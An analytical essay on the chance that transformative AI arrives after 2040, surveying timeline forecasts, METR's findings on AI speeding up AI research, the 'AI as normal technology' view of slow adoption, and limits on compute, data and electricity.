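# What the world would look like if transformative AI arrived late

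## What "late" means, and why the cause of the delay matters

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that changes civilization as much as farming or industry did. In *Broad Timelines* (Forethought, 2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives three examples: AI that doubles the world's rate of technological progress, AI that makes half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that could take over from humanity if its goals were bad. Many plans now assume that AI like this will arrive within a few years.

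"Late" here means that transformative AI arrives after about 2040. The world would then spend fifteen years or more with AI that is useful, and perhaps present in every office, but not transformative. Vaccines, power lines and parliaments would matter in those years much as they do now, and people who fund or build such things need some idea of what to expect. The exact date is a convention. It falls just after the middle of Ord's forecast and leaves enough time for a project begun in 2026 to finish before transformative AI arrives.

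### Late for what

People who argue about AI timelines are often waiting for different events, which could happen many years apart. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists several: the first AI system with a particular ability, the first large effect on the physical world, AI taking over AI research, and the point of no return, after which human decisions no longer change the outcome.

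Whether AI arrives late depends on which milestone is being dated. Suppose that in 2029 a company has a model in its own data center that does AI research better than its staff, but hospitals, ministries and building firms need until 2045 to reorganize around such models. AI would then have come early as a capability but late as a change in the economy. Superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at virtually every mental task, could come later still if automated research yields less than its builders hoped.

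Ord defines his threshold by AI's effects on the world, because he wants a date by which plans must have produced results. The threshold is vague, and some of his examples could occur without others. AI might double the pace of science while most people keep their jobs because customers prefer a human or the law requires one. With a more precise test, such as whether AI can replace 99 percent of fully remote jobs, the date depends on how hard the last few of those jobs are to automate, which matters little to someone deciding whether to start a fifteen-year project.

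### What forecasters expect

Ord thinks transformative AI is about equally likely to arrive before or after 2038, his median date. He gives an 80 percent chance that it is between 3 and 100 years away. He therefore gives late arrival a little under a 50 percent chance.

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, expects transformative AI much sooner. His threshold is AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the version of his forecast that Ord discusses, the most likely year was 2028 and the median was 2030, but the 80 percent interval extended past 2050. Ord divided the forecast by US presidential terms and found that 24 percent of the probability fell after January 2037. So even one of the best-known advocates of short timelines gave late arrival a probability too high for planners to ignore.

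Kokotajlo and his colleagues have since changed their forecasts substantially, in both directions. In December 2025, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's earlier model had. By April, according to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo had moved his median for that milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. The largest shift came in November, after METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, assessed Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

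METR's team spent eleven weeks examining how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic is improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively credits AI with about 80 percent of the speedup. The speedup estimate is loose, ranging from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace depending on how one analyzes the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot retrace METR's reasoning.

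Forecasters still reacted strongly. Cotra (2026) points out in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), including Kokotajlo, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They mean roughly the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human team without AI. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028. Less than three months earlier, their model had put the chance of such a large speedup by November at under 4 percent, even on its most aggressive settings.

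Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, changed his forecast less in response to the same news. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a conversation with Kokotajlo published in late November, Erdil gives a 10 to 20 percent chance over three years to the feedback loop that Kokotajlo expects, in which AI improves AI on a fixed stock of computing power and keeps doing so through many orders of magnitude. His median date for full automation is 2040, which puts half of his probability on dates that count as late here.

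The latest dates come from a survey. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports forecasts made in April and May by a standing panel of AI scientists, economists and other specialists, and by superforecasters, who are people with an outstanding record at prediction. They forecast when a commercially available system would outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. More than half of the panel had to agree that such a system existed. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance of happening before 2100 and, supposing that it did happen, a median year of 2050 and a 25 percent chance of it happening by 2039. The superforecasters' median year was 2047.

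These medians are easy to misread because they leave out the 20 percent chance that the event does not happen this century. Multiplying the estimates together gives about a one-in-five chance by 2039, though medians do not multiply exactly. But when the institute asked the same experts about AI's impact on society by 2040, they gave an average probability of 35 percent to the top two levels of a scale on which agriculture is the example for the lower of the two. They seem to think that AI could remake society before it passes the institute's test. The impact question is the better guide for a planner who cares about effects, and it implies about a 65 percent chance of late arrival, compared with 80 percent from the estimate based on the test.

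The panel has underestimated the speed of AI progress on at least one nearer-term question. It expected the longest software task that an AI could complete with 80 percent reliability to reach between three and four hours by the end of 2026. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model on May 8, before the survey closed. Software answers are easy to check, so this result is weaker evidence about nursing homes or law courts, but it is a reason to expect somewhat earlier dates than the panel gave.

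The forecasts also differ in their stated conditions, and this difference matters more for late worlds than any gap between medians. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) explain that they assume AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible, deliberately leaving out government intervention to slow it down. Ord states no such condition. A reader who takes the AI Futures Project's dates as predictions of what will actually happen is unknowingly assuming that there is no chance of a treaty to slow AI development.

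### Investments that need the time

A long-horizon investment is spending or work whose benefits come mostly ten or more years later. Founding a research field is one example. When Ord met Allan Dafoe about ten years ago, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance"; the field now has hundreds of practitioners. A vaccine platform, a method of making vaccines that manufacturers can adapt to new germs, takes years of trials and factory building before it proves useful. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) mentions a new, similarly long-term philanthropic project, backed by Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, that aims to end respiratory infections such as the common cold. An institutional reform, such as a change in how a civil service recruits, brings benefits when the recruits reach senior posts. A clean power plant may need a decade of permits and construction and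 then run for several more. An endowment is the clearest example because its purpose is to spend later.

Ord estimates how much the prospect of early AI reduces the value of such things, using a book as his example. He thinks the book needs about five years to have real impact, and he gives transformative AI a one-in-five chance of coming within that time, so the book keeps 80 percent of the value he would otherwise have assigned to it. On the same forecast, a project that only starts to have an impact in 2041 keeps a bit less than half its value. Even after a substantial reduction, a project is often still worth choosing, because a person's best option is often several times better than the next.

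But the calculation subtracts only the futures in which AI arrives first, and counts all the others at full value. Ord does not think those other futures would resemble the present (by 2035, he says, a bubble may have burst and Taiwan may have been invaded). If he is right, the simple discount does not work.

### Why the cause matters

A planner needs a conditional forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) illustrates the term with the question of how the chances of a stock market crash change if one party wins an election. The question here is how the chances of other events change if transformative AI has not arrived by 2040.

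They change because AI is already advancing. It has money, chips and talented people behind it, and it has begun to speed up its own development. If 2040 comes without transformative AI, either the problem was much harder than it looked or something got in the way. Someone living in that year would have good reason to suspect some large event or obstacle between now and then.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong the inference can be. Suppose there are a hundred possible futures, of which ten contain a severe financial crash, ten contain a treaty that restrains AI, and eighty contain neither. AI is late in five of the crash futures, eight of the treaty futures, and eight of the other eighty. Of these 21 late futures, 13, or about 62 percent, contain a crash or a treaty, compared with 20 percent of all hundred futures. The share is higher because AI is late more often in futures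 with a crash or a treaty, not because crashes or treaties have become more common.

Whatever delayed AI would have had other effects too. A crash shrinks budgets, a treaty changes how governments deal with one another, and a war redirects trade. The value of a vaccine platform in "the late world" is therefore an average of its values under each cause, weighted by the share of late futures that each cause accounts for. An estimate based on 2026 with the AI removed would describe a future that may be very unlikely.

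Two hypothetical worlds both get transformative AI in 2045. In one, the AI companies' share prices collapsed around 2028, wiping out their donors' fortunes and many of the safety teams. Governments had deficits to worry about, voters lost interest in AI, and nobody wrote rules for a technology that seemed to have failed. When investment returned in the late 2030s, the race restarted more or less where it had stopped. In the other world, the large powers signed a treaty in 2029 that limited how capable new models could be. The companies kept selling their existing models at a profit, inspectors learned how to check data centers, and safety researchers got fifteen years of steady work.

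Transformative AI arrives on the same date in both worlds. A research institute on arms control verification would have been nearly useless in the first and might have been among the best investments of the century in the second. The order of events matters for an endowment, because a fund that held AI shares in 2028 lost much of its money, while one that held cash could buy other assets cheaply.

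The strength of this argument depends on how surprising a late arrival would be. Kokotajlo would be shocked by a world without transformative AI in 2040, and such a world would need a big explanation. Erdil considers it about an even bet, requiring no calamity, only the ordinary difficulty of the work. A delay of that kind might leave budgets and politics much as they were. The more one trusts METR's findings, the less likely a late arrival seems, and the more likely it is that a delay, if one happens, would involve outside interference.

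Six causes of delay cover most of what people have proposed:

- AI becomes very capable, but firms, governments and households take decades to change how they work around it.
- Developers run short of something that progress needs, such as training data, chips, electricity or new ideas.
- A financial crash cuts off the money and brings on an AI winter, a period of years in which funding for AI and interest in it collapse.
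- Governments or companies deliberately hold AI back, by slowing its progress or by stopping it.
- A war over Taiwan cuts off the West's largest source of advanced chips.
- A pandemic or a nuclear war damages civilization so badly that AI research stops along with much else.

The causes of delay are not mutually exclusive. A war over Taiwan would very likely cause a crash, and a narrowly avoided catastrophe could persuade governments to sign a treaty.

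## The view that AI will be powerful but slow to change the economy

AI could arrive late because people take decades to reorganize their work around it, even without a crash, treaty or war. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave this view its best-known form in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet and expect it to redefine most work, but gradually. Many readers miss this because the word "normal" misleads them. Narayanan and Kapoor think their argument holds even if models keep improving quickly, so it doesn't depend on progress stalling for lack of data, chips or ideas.

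### From a better model to a different economy

Narayanan and Kapoor call a language model a method. Someone has to turn it into an application, such as a coding agent, and then workers have to adopt it and learn when to trust it. The slowest step is adaptation, in which firms change whom they hire and how they divide work, and legislatures change the law. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) said that adaptation takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering, where workers adopted AI early.

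Poor reliability slows the move from method to application. If an agent always succeeds on the same 70 percent of tasks, a firm can hand over just those. But if it fails unpredictably three times in ten on every task, someone has to check all of its work. Narayanan's team found that common benchmarks for agents do not distinguish between these cases. Across models released over about two years, accuracy had risen sharply, but reliability had risen by only five or ten percentage points.

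In safety-critical work the delay is longer, often for good reason. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes a tool from the health software company Epic that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases. It was trained partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, a signal that can't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the condition. Narayanan and Kapoor also looked at about 50 uses of prediction in decisions about people, such as criminal risk scoring, and found that most still used decades-old statistical techniques.

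Elsewhere the obstacles are more mundane. Much of what an organization knows is not written down, so an AI cannot learn it by reading. Rules can also stay in force after they stop being useful. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) point out in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, even though the drawbacks of not modernizing it have become obvious.

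Their main precedent is the electrification of factories, which they take from the economist Paul David. A steam-powered factory had one massive engine that drove all its machines through gears and belts. When electricity came, owners replaced the steam engine with an electric power source, changed nothing else, and gained little. Wires could carry power anywhere in the factory, so machines could be arranged in the order of the work. But to take advantage of this, owners had to rebuild the factory around the production line and find new ways to train, hire and manage people. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station, the benefits hardly showed in the productivity statistics. Narayanan thinks that a firm hoping to simply swap an employee for an AI agent is repeating the factory owners' mistake.

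### What happened to software engineers

Software engineering is a hard test for this view. The models are very good at it, engineers adopted them fast, and few regulations stand in the way. Narayanan and Kapoor (2026), in *Why AI hasn’t replaced software engineers, and won’t*, describe the job as a sandwich. Engineers decide what to build, write the code, and deliver the result, which includes testing it and answering for it when it breaks. AI has reduced the work in the middle layer. They cite a study of 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, which found that AI agents led to eight times as many lines of code but only 30 percent more releases.

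Employment has held up too. Economists at the Federal Reserve found that the number of software engineers in the US is still growing, though about three percentage points a year more slowly than it would have without AI. New York State asks companies that announce mass layoffs to say whether AI was a cause. By late May 2026 one company, Nespresso, had ticked the box, for 46 of the roughly 25,000 workers laid off. (Companies might have reasons not to tick it, so the true number could well be higher.)

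These figures show that AI had not replaced software engineers by the middle of 2026, but the title's claim that it won't replace them needs more support. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that once anyone can delegate a decision to AI, that decision no longer gives a firm an advantage over its competitors, and people move on to harder ones. That may be true, but it does not follow that firms will pay as many people to make the harder decisions. An AI that could interview customers and vouch for its own code would reduce the need for people in the outer layers as well. Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that even if the technical barriers disappear, societies can keep humans accountable through law and shared norms. Societies can do this, but the delay would then depend on a political choice, and some countries may choose differently.

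### Strong models, modest effects

The gap between what AI could do and what it had done to the economy was very wide by the end of 2026. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. The same month, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that Fable 5.2 scored 41.3 percent on the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real paid freelance projects and measures how often their work is at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent scored 2.5 percent when *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) introduced the test.

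Ordinary workplaces have changed much less. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) cites Census Bureau figures showing that a quarter of US businesses use AI. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53 percent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37 percent.

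The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimates that building data centers has raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent counting the stock market boom that came with it. Those gains come from investment in AI and would fade if the investment stopped. He calls the signs that using AI makes workers more productive "debatable and not large".

Narayanan and Kapoor's theory predicts a gap like this. The Remote Labor Index is also less of a problem for them than it first appears, because the client in a freelance project handles much of the outer layers by deciding what to commission and judging the result. The speed of the improvement and the proofs are harder to reconcile with the theory. In July, Narayanan said that language models seemed to be nowhere close to making the surprising connections behind great scientific discoveries, apart from perhaps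 a few cases in narrow domains. By November, that was already hard to maintain for mathematics. He could reply that proofs are easy to check and that AI does best where checking is easy, which still fairly describes where it has advanced most.

### A calculation

Economists can turn such figures into a rough estimate of productivity growth by multiplying the share of tasks that AI affects by the average cost saving on those tasks. Productivity here means output for a given amount of labor and capital together.

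Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, used this method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He started from an estimate that AI could help with about 20 percent of tasks in the US economy, and assumed that using it would be worthwhile for 23 percent of those within ten years, or 4.6 percent of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI would cut the labor cost of a task by about 27 percent. Since labor is a little over half of total cost, the total saving was about 14.4 percent. Multiplying 4.6 percent by 14.4 percent gives a gain of 0.66 percent, spread over a decade.

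Acemoglu's inputs came from early models and are now out of date. One way to rerun the calculation is to start from how much people use AI. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay cites an August 2024 study which found that 40 percent of US adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours, raising labor productivity by 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Those figures imply that AI saved about a quarter of the time on the work where people used it. According to Gallup, 16 percent of employees use AI daily. If they use it for a quarter of their hours, that is 4 percent of all work hours. With the same time saving, the gain is about 0.5 percent, most of what Acemoglu expected over a decade. But the share of hours is a guess, and halving it would halve the gain.

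Another estimate starts from what AI can do. If firms used AI for 41 percent of the tasks that Acemoglu counted as suitable, matching the Remote Labor Index score, and saved 80 percent of the labor cost after paying someone to check the results, the gain would be about 3.5 percent. Over ten years, that would add about a third of a percentage point to annual growth, enough to help a government's budget, though most people might not notice it.

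| Inputs | Share of all tasks | Cost saving | Productivity gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's 2024 estimate | 4.6% | 14.4% | 0.66% |
| Use at work in late 2026 | 4% | 13% | 0.5% |
| AI does 41% of suitable tasks | 8.2% | 43% | 3.5% |
| AI does 40% of all tasks | 40% | 43% | 17% |

The gain in the last row is 17 percent over ten years, or about 1.6 percent a year. US productivity in this sense has grown by about 1 percent a year or less in recent decades. A gain of this size comes close to Ord's example of AI that doubles the rate of technological progress. The cost saving is the same as in the row above, so the whole difference comes from the share of tasks. People who expect a plateau think this share will stay small for a long time.

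The method works best for small changes. It counts only cheaper ways of doing existing tasks, so it leaves out new medicines, new industries and faster research. It may also overstate savings. If AI writes code eight times as fast but firms release only 30 percent more software, much of the apparent saving never reaches customers.

### Life on a plateau

Narayanan and Kapoor decline to describe 2035 or 2045. When the *AI 2027* team asks them about 2027, they answer that it will look much like 2025, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* dismisses detailed scenarios as meaningful only to people who already share the superintelligence worldview. But someone deciding whether to fund a fifteen-year project needs some picture of those years, and one can be pieced together from their work.

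Kokotajlo expects nothing like a plateau, but even he thinks that AI frozen at its mid-2026 level would still transform the world on the scale of the internet over 20 years, according to Rodriguez and Cox's (2026) summary of an interview with him for the 80,000 Hours podcast. How large a change that is depends on what one thinks the internet did. In *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank talk, Narayanan notes that most knowledge work now runs through the internet and that the internet decimated some professions, yet had only a small effect on productivity.

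Most adults would still have jobs, and much of their work would be telling AI what to do and checking that it had done it. Narayanan compares the future knowledge worker to a crane operator, who controls the machine while it does the heavy lifting. In some fields, cheaper work would create more demand. For example, AI has made it easier to file lawsuits, and somebody has to handle them. People looking for their first job would probably be hurt most, because firms that need fewer workers tend to slow hiring before they fire anyone.

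Growth might be a few tenths of a percentage point faster than otherwise, as in the third row of the table. Governments would have a little more money, but pensions and debt would still be problems. Some of the gains would cancel out. If both sides in a lawsuit use AI to write longer briefs, each spends less time per page, but neither is better off.

Science would speed up unevenly. AI would produce proofs and candidate drugs faster than people could study or test them, but new treatments would still need clinical trials, which can take 10 to 15 years and require thousands of patients. A funder who expected a plateau might therefore do better to pay for trial capacity than for more drug candidates. Narayanan also expects new jobs for people who study AI's solutions and work out why they are correct.

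Politics would often be about AI, but mostly one industry at a time. Legislators would argue about whether an AI may prescribe medicine and who pays when it makes a mistake. Narayanan and Kapoor expect the harms to resemble those of earlier technologies in capitalist societies, and their main example is inequality. Narayanan also warned his audience of AI researchers that meekly accepting their own replacement would make an existing political backlash worse.

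During the plateau, AI would differ most from a normal technology in how quickly people could misuse it. A criminal can start using a new model the day it comes out, while a company has to retrain staff and get legal approval before it benefits. Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) accept this in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, and add that adversaries, especially states, can match the most advanced models within months. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had asked in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (Thompson, 2026) whether AI is normal. By their account, Thompson agrees with them about jobs but thinks the dangers justify extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release. Kapoor and Narayanan would rather spread defenses across society, because restrictions on models depend on a single chokepoint that they expect to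 fail.

This view holds that organizations adapt slowly, which makes defending against AI misuse harder than its proponents suggest, because the defenders are organizations too. A hospital that needs ten years to replace its computer systems would spend those ten years exposed to attackers with the latest models. Work on cybersecurity and pandemic preparedness would therefore be more valuable during a plateau than it was before AI, even if the economy hardly changed.

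### AI that automates AI research

Slow adoption in hospitals and law firms does not slow an AI company that uses its own models. The company's work is already digital, its staff know the tools better than anyone, and it doesn't need permission to try a new training method. Kokotajlo complains in the interview that AI companies are automating their own jobs first, when the world would be better off if they automated them last. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that this automation is well under way. If it continues, the models available to a hospital in 2032 could be vastly better than those of 2026, even if the hospital had made little use of the earlier ones.

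The original essay said little about recursive self-improvement, which surprised Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027* who wrote a long response. Narayanan and Kapoor answered in their guide that the main obstacles to powerful AI lie outside the system, so an AI cannot remove them by improving its own design. In his July keynote, Narayanan added that people use the term for different things. At one extreme, an AI tests many small changes to its successor and keeps those that work, which he considers little more than an automated search for better settings. At the other, AI replaces the creativity of hundreds of thousands of researchers. He thinks AI could soon improve itself greatly in ways that are easy to measure, such as speed and efficiency, but that humanlike AI, a transformed economy and superintelligence would not automatically follow.

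This answer works well for physical or legal obstacles, such as clinical trials, but much less well when people have to learn new habits. An AI that could do a whole job, including deciding what to do and handling the result, would leave its users with less to learn. Investors could also build new companies around it, with no old routines to change. Unlike electric motors, which could not help design the factories that used them, AI could help design these companies.

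Some dangers don't depend on AI spreading through the economy. Ord counts AI that could take over from humanity as transformative, and such an AI might exist inside one company's data centers while most offices still used AI to draft emails. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay explicitly leaves out military AI, and armed forces that fear falling behind may adopt the technology before people are comfortable with it.

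Narayanan and Kapoor concede more than their titles suggest. Narayanan told his audience that their framework holds "unless and until" there is some discontinuity, such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. In a footnote to the guide, they acknowledge that the whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves self-improvement. They also say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about the thesis, since it concerns what happens after a model leaves the laboratory. That is consistent, but it leaves economic data as the main test of the thesis, and if Kokotajlo is right, those data would be among the last things to change.

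### How long adoption could delay AI

Narayanan expects the reorganization of work to take "a couple of decades", which would put its completion in the mid-2040s. If it took 40 years, as it did with electricity, it would be complete in about 2062, counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Both dates count as late, but they rest on the assumption that people remain in charge of the important steps the whole time.

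How plausible that is depends on when AI can do those steps itself. In the July interview, Kokotajlo gave the end of 2028 as his median date for the full automation of AI research. If he is right, transformative AI would arrive late only if slow adoption held back rapidly improving systems for another eleven years. That might happen in courts, hospitals and construction, where licensing and physical buildings slow change, but it is hard to believe it would happen with software or anything else a new company can sell online. The world would also have dangerously capable AI during those years.

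Slow adoption matters much more under the forecast that Erdil gave Patel. If full automation arrives in 2040, Erdil's median, even a five-year lag in adoption would push the economic transformation well past the cutoff. Slow adoption could plausibly add a decade or two to a delay that had some other cause. It probably could not make AI late by itself if the companies finish automating their own research in the next few years.

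## The view that data, chips, electricity or new ideas will run short

A shortage would delay the development of AI, whereas slow adoption delays the effects of AI that companies have already built. Developers have improved their models partly by using far more computing power, or compute, which takes chips, electricity and construction sites. They also need training data and ideas about what to try next. If any of these ran short, the automation of AI research that Kokotajlo expects by the end of 2028 might come much later.

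### The limits as they looked in 2024

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), by the research group Epoch AI, is the best-known estimate of the physical limits. The compute used in the largest training runs was then growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI estimated the largest single run that each input would allow by 2030, taking suppliers' expansion plans into account. The table compares these runs with the roughly 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023.

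| Input | Supply for one run by 2030 | Largest run, as a multiple of GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 500 to 15,000 |
| Electricity at linked US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 1,000 to 100,000 |
| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million Nvidia H100s | 5,000 to 300,000 |
| Training data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens (pieces of words) | 3,000 to 10 million |
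| Time | Steps that must run one after another | 150,000 to 5 million |

If the compute used in training keeps growing fourfold a year, a training run by 2030 would use about 10,000 times as much as GPT-4's did. Epoch AI concluded that a run of this size was probably feasible, and that electricity would run short first.

The electricity estimate started from Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, whose training drew 27 megawatts. A run in 2030 would be 5,000 times larger, but better chips, lower numerical precision and longer runs would together cut the power it needs by a factor of 24. It would still need about 200 times as much power as Llama, or roughly 6 gigawatts. That was a huge amount for one customer, since all US data centers together were using about 20 gigawatts at the time, but it was small compared with the country's 1,200 gigawatts of generating capacity. A company willing to pay for new gas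 or solar plants could get more power within three to five years.

In 2024, two late stages of production, high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, limited the output of AI chips more than making the processors did. An AI processor needs the memory to supply it with data quickly, and the packaging to join processor and memory closely enough to work as one unit.

### Supply and demand in 2026

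Chip supply has kept growing fast. According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, the total computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The size of the largest single data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024. Broadcom's shipments of TPUs, the AI chips that Google designs, doubled in computing power between the second and third quarters of 2026. Output could not have grown this fast unless the supply of packaging and memory had also grown since 2024.

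In May 2026, Epoch AI found that demand for tokens, the units in which companies sell AI output, appeared to be far outgrowing the capacity to produce them. Researchers cannot run experiments on chips that are serving customers. Improved efficiency has relieved some of the pressure. The capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while raw computing power grew 2.6 times.

The leading developers can also take a larger share of the world's chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 percent of global AI compute in 2025. But from a starting point of about a quarter, their share can at most quadruple, and after that their compute can grow no faster than the world's total.

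Training data is harder to measure. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025. Better data accounted for a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better model designs for a 3.7-fold gain. This suggests a data shortage could be serious, because nobody is producing another body of text on the scale of the internet, and filtering the existing text can help only so much. Patel and Han did not test whether AI-written text can fill the gap. They also note that small models benefit unusually strongly from clean data, and that their measure of efficiency doesn't capture much of the research on model design, which went into making larger runs possible.

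At Anthropic, at least, data had not run out by late 2026. The company published its record of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text before developers train it further on particular skills. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) that an unreleased model from November had a much lower loss than its predecessors and scored well above Fable 5.2 on general capability. If useful text had run short, the loss should have levelled off instead.

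### Larger projects take longer to build

Even if every input remains available, delivery may take longer as AI companies grow. In *Compute Scaling Will Slow Down Due to Increasing Lead Times* (2025), Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI estimate that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the lead time. They write that a company can rent a few thousand chips almost at once, but buying tens of thousands takes about half a year, building a new data center takes one to two years, and building a new chip factory takes four to five.

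Investors rarely fund a thousandfold expansion all at once. They fund one stage, see what it earns, and then decide whether to fund the next, so growth slows when each stage takes longer to build. OpenAI had perhaps $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that amount was growing by a factor of 2.2 each year. On that trend, it would have a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer lead times would delay this until about 2035.

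Spending has not slowed yet. According to Epoch AI's latest figures, OpenAI's spending on compute is growing threefold a year and Anthropic's fourfold, to nearly 10 billion dollars in the third quarter of 2026. This doesn't refute Edelman and Ho, because the longest waits begin when a single company needs about 300 billion dollars' worth of compute and existing chip factories can no longer supply it. Some projects also finish much faster than usual. xAI, for example, built its first Colossus data center in 122 days. Growth would slow far more abruptly if financing stopped or Taiwan's factories closed, but Edelman and Ho's argument assumes that neither happens.

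### From slower compute to slower progress

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much a slowdown in compute would delay AI. It measures progress by the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would take to do the tasks that an AI completes at a given success rate. For software tasks at 50 percent success, the time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

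Their model has four quantities. Y is the time horizon. C is the compute a developer uses to train a model, and E is the compute the developer uses for experiments. A is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how much more a given amount of training compute achieves than it would with older methods.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker assume that Y depends on A multiplied by C, so that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms is as good as doubling the training compute. For algorithmic progress they borrow a standard equation from the economics of research:

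growth rate of A = a constant × E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ describes how much extra experiments help, and β describes how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones are used up. Suppose E grows at a steady rate. If A lags behind, the fraction gets larger and A grows faster, and if A gets ahead, the reverse happens. A's growth rate settles when the top and bottom of the fraction grow equally fast, which happens when A grows at λ/β times the rate of E.

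Now let training compute and experimental compute both grow at a rate g. Then:

growth rate of Y = s × (1 + λ/β) × g

Here s is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when A × C rises by 1 percent. If s stays constant, so does the whole coefficient of g, and the growth of the time horizon is proportional to the growth of compute. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker estimate s at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for λ/β. With these values, a 1 percent rise in compute raises the time horizon by roughly 0.9 percent.

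The proportionality depends on s being constant. Two families of openly available models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, offer evidence on this because the developers used the same algorithms within each family and varied the compute. If s is constant, time horizon plotted against compute on logarithmic axes should form a straight line with the same slope in both families. A single slope explained about 91 percent of the variation within the groups compared, and 95 percent after correcting for the different balances of data and size in the smaller and larger models.

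This evidence supports the theory but does not settle the matter, as the paper acknowledges. The paper covers only two model families, infers many of the time horizons from other benchmarks, and finds signs that the line bends downward at the top. A bend would lengthen the delays, because each further gain would take more compute than the last.

If a developer's model can handle tasks that take a person one working day, its time horizon has to double about 4.4 times to reach a working month of about 21 days. At seven months per doubling, this takes a little over two and a half years. If the growth rate of compute halves, each doubling takes 14 months and the same improvement takes about five years.

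Whitfill, Snodin and Becker based their forecast on OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at about its old rate until 2028 and then more slowly. In this forecast, AI reaches a one-month time horizon at 50 percent reliability in 2033, compared with 2029 if the old trend continues. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because more of the progress toward them happens after the slowdown begins.

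### The forecast and the latest measurements

Models have since improved much faster than the seven-month trend. In January 2026, the longest measured time horizon was about five hours, at 50 percent reliability. Cotra calculated in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the old trend would bring it to somewhat under 20 hours by the end of the year. METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026), on November 20. According to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months.

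If the time horizon doubled only every 14 months from now on, it would still grow from a week to a month by the spring of 2029, four years earlier than in the slowdown forecast. At the current rate, it would pass three months by January 2028, before the slowdown in OpenAI's projection begins.

The model's central relationship also fits poorly with recent progress. Its builders found that OpenAI's compute and time horizon had been growing at nearly the same rate, a little over threefold a year. Time horizon has recently doubled every 3.6 months, which is tenfold growth a year, so compute should have grown about tenfold too. But spending at OpenAI and Anthropic grew only three- to fourfold, and cheaper chips explain some of the gap but far from all of it.

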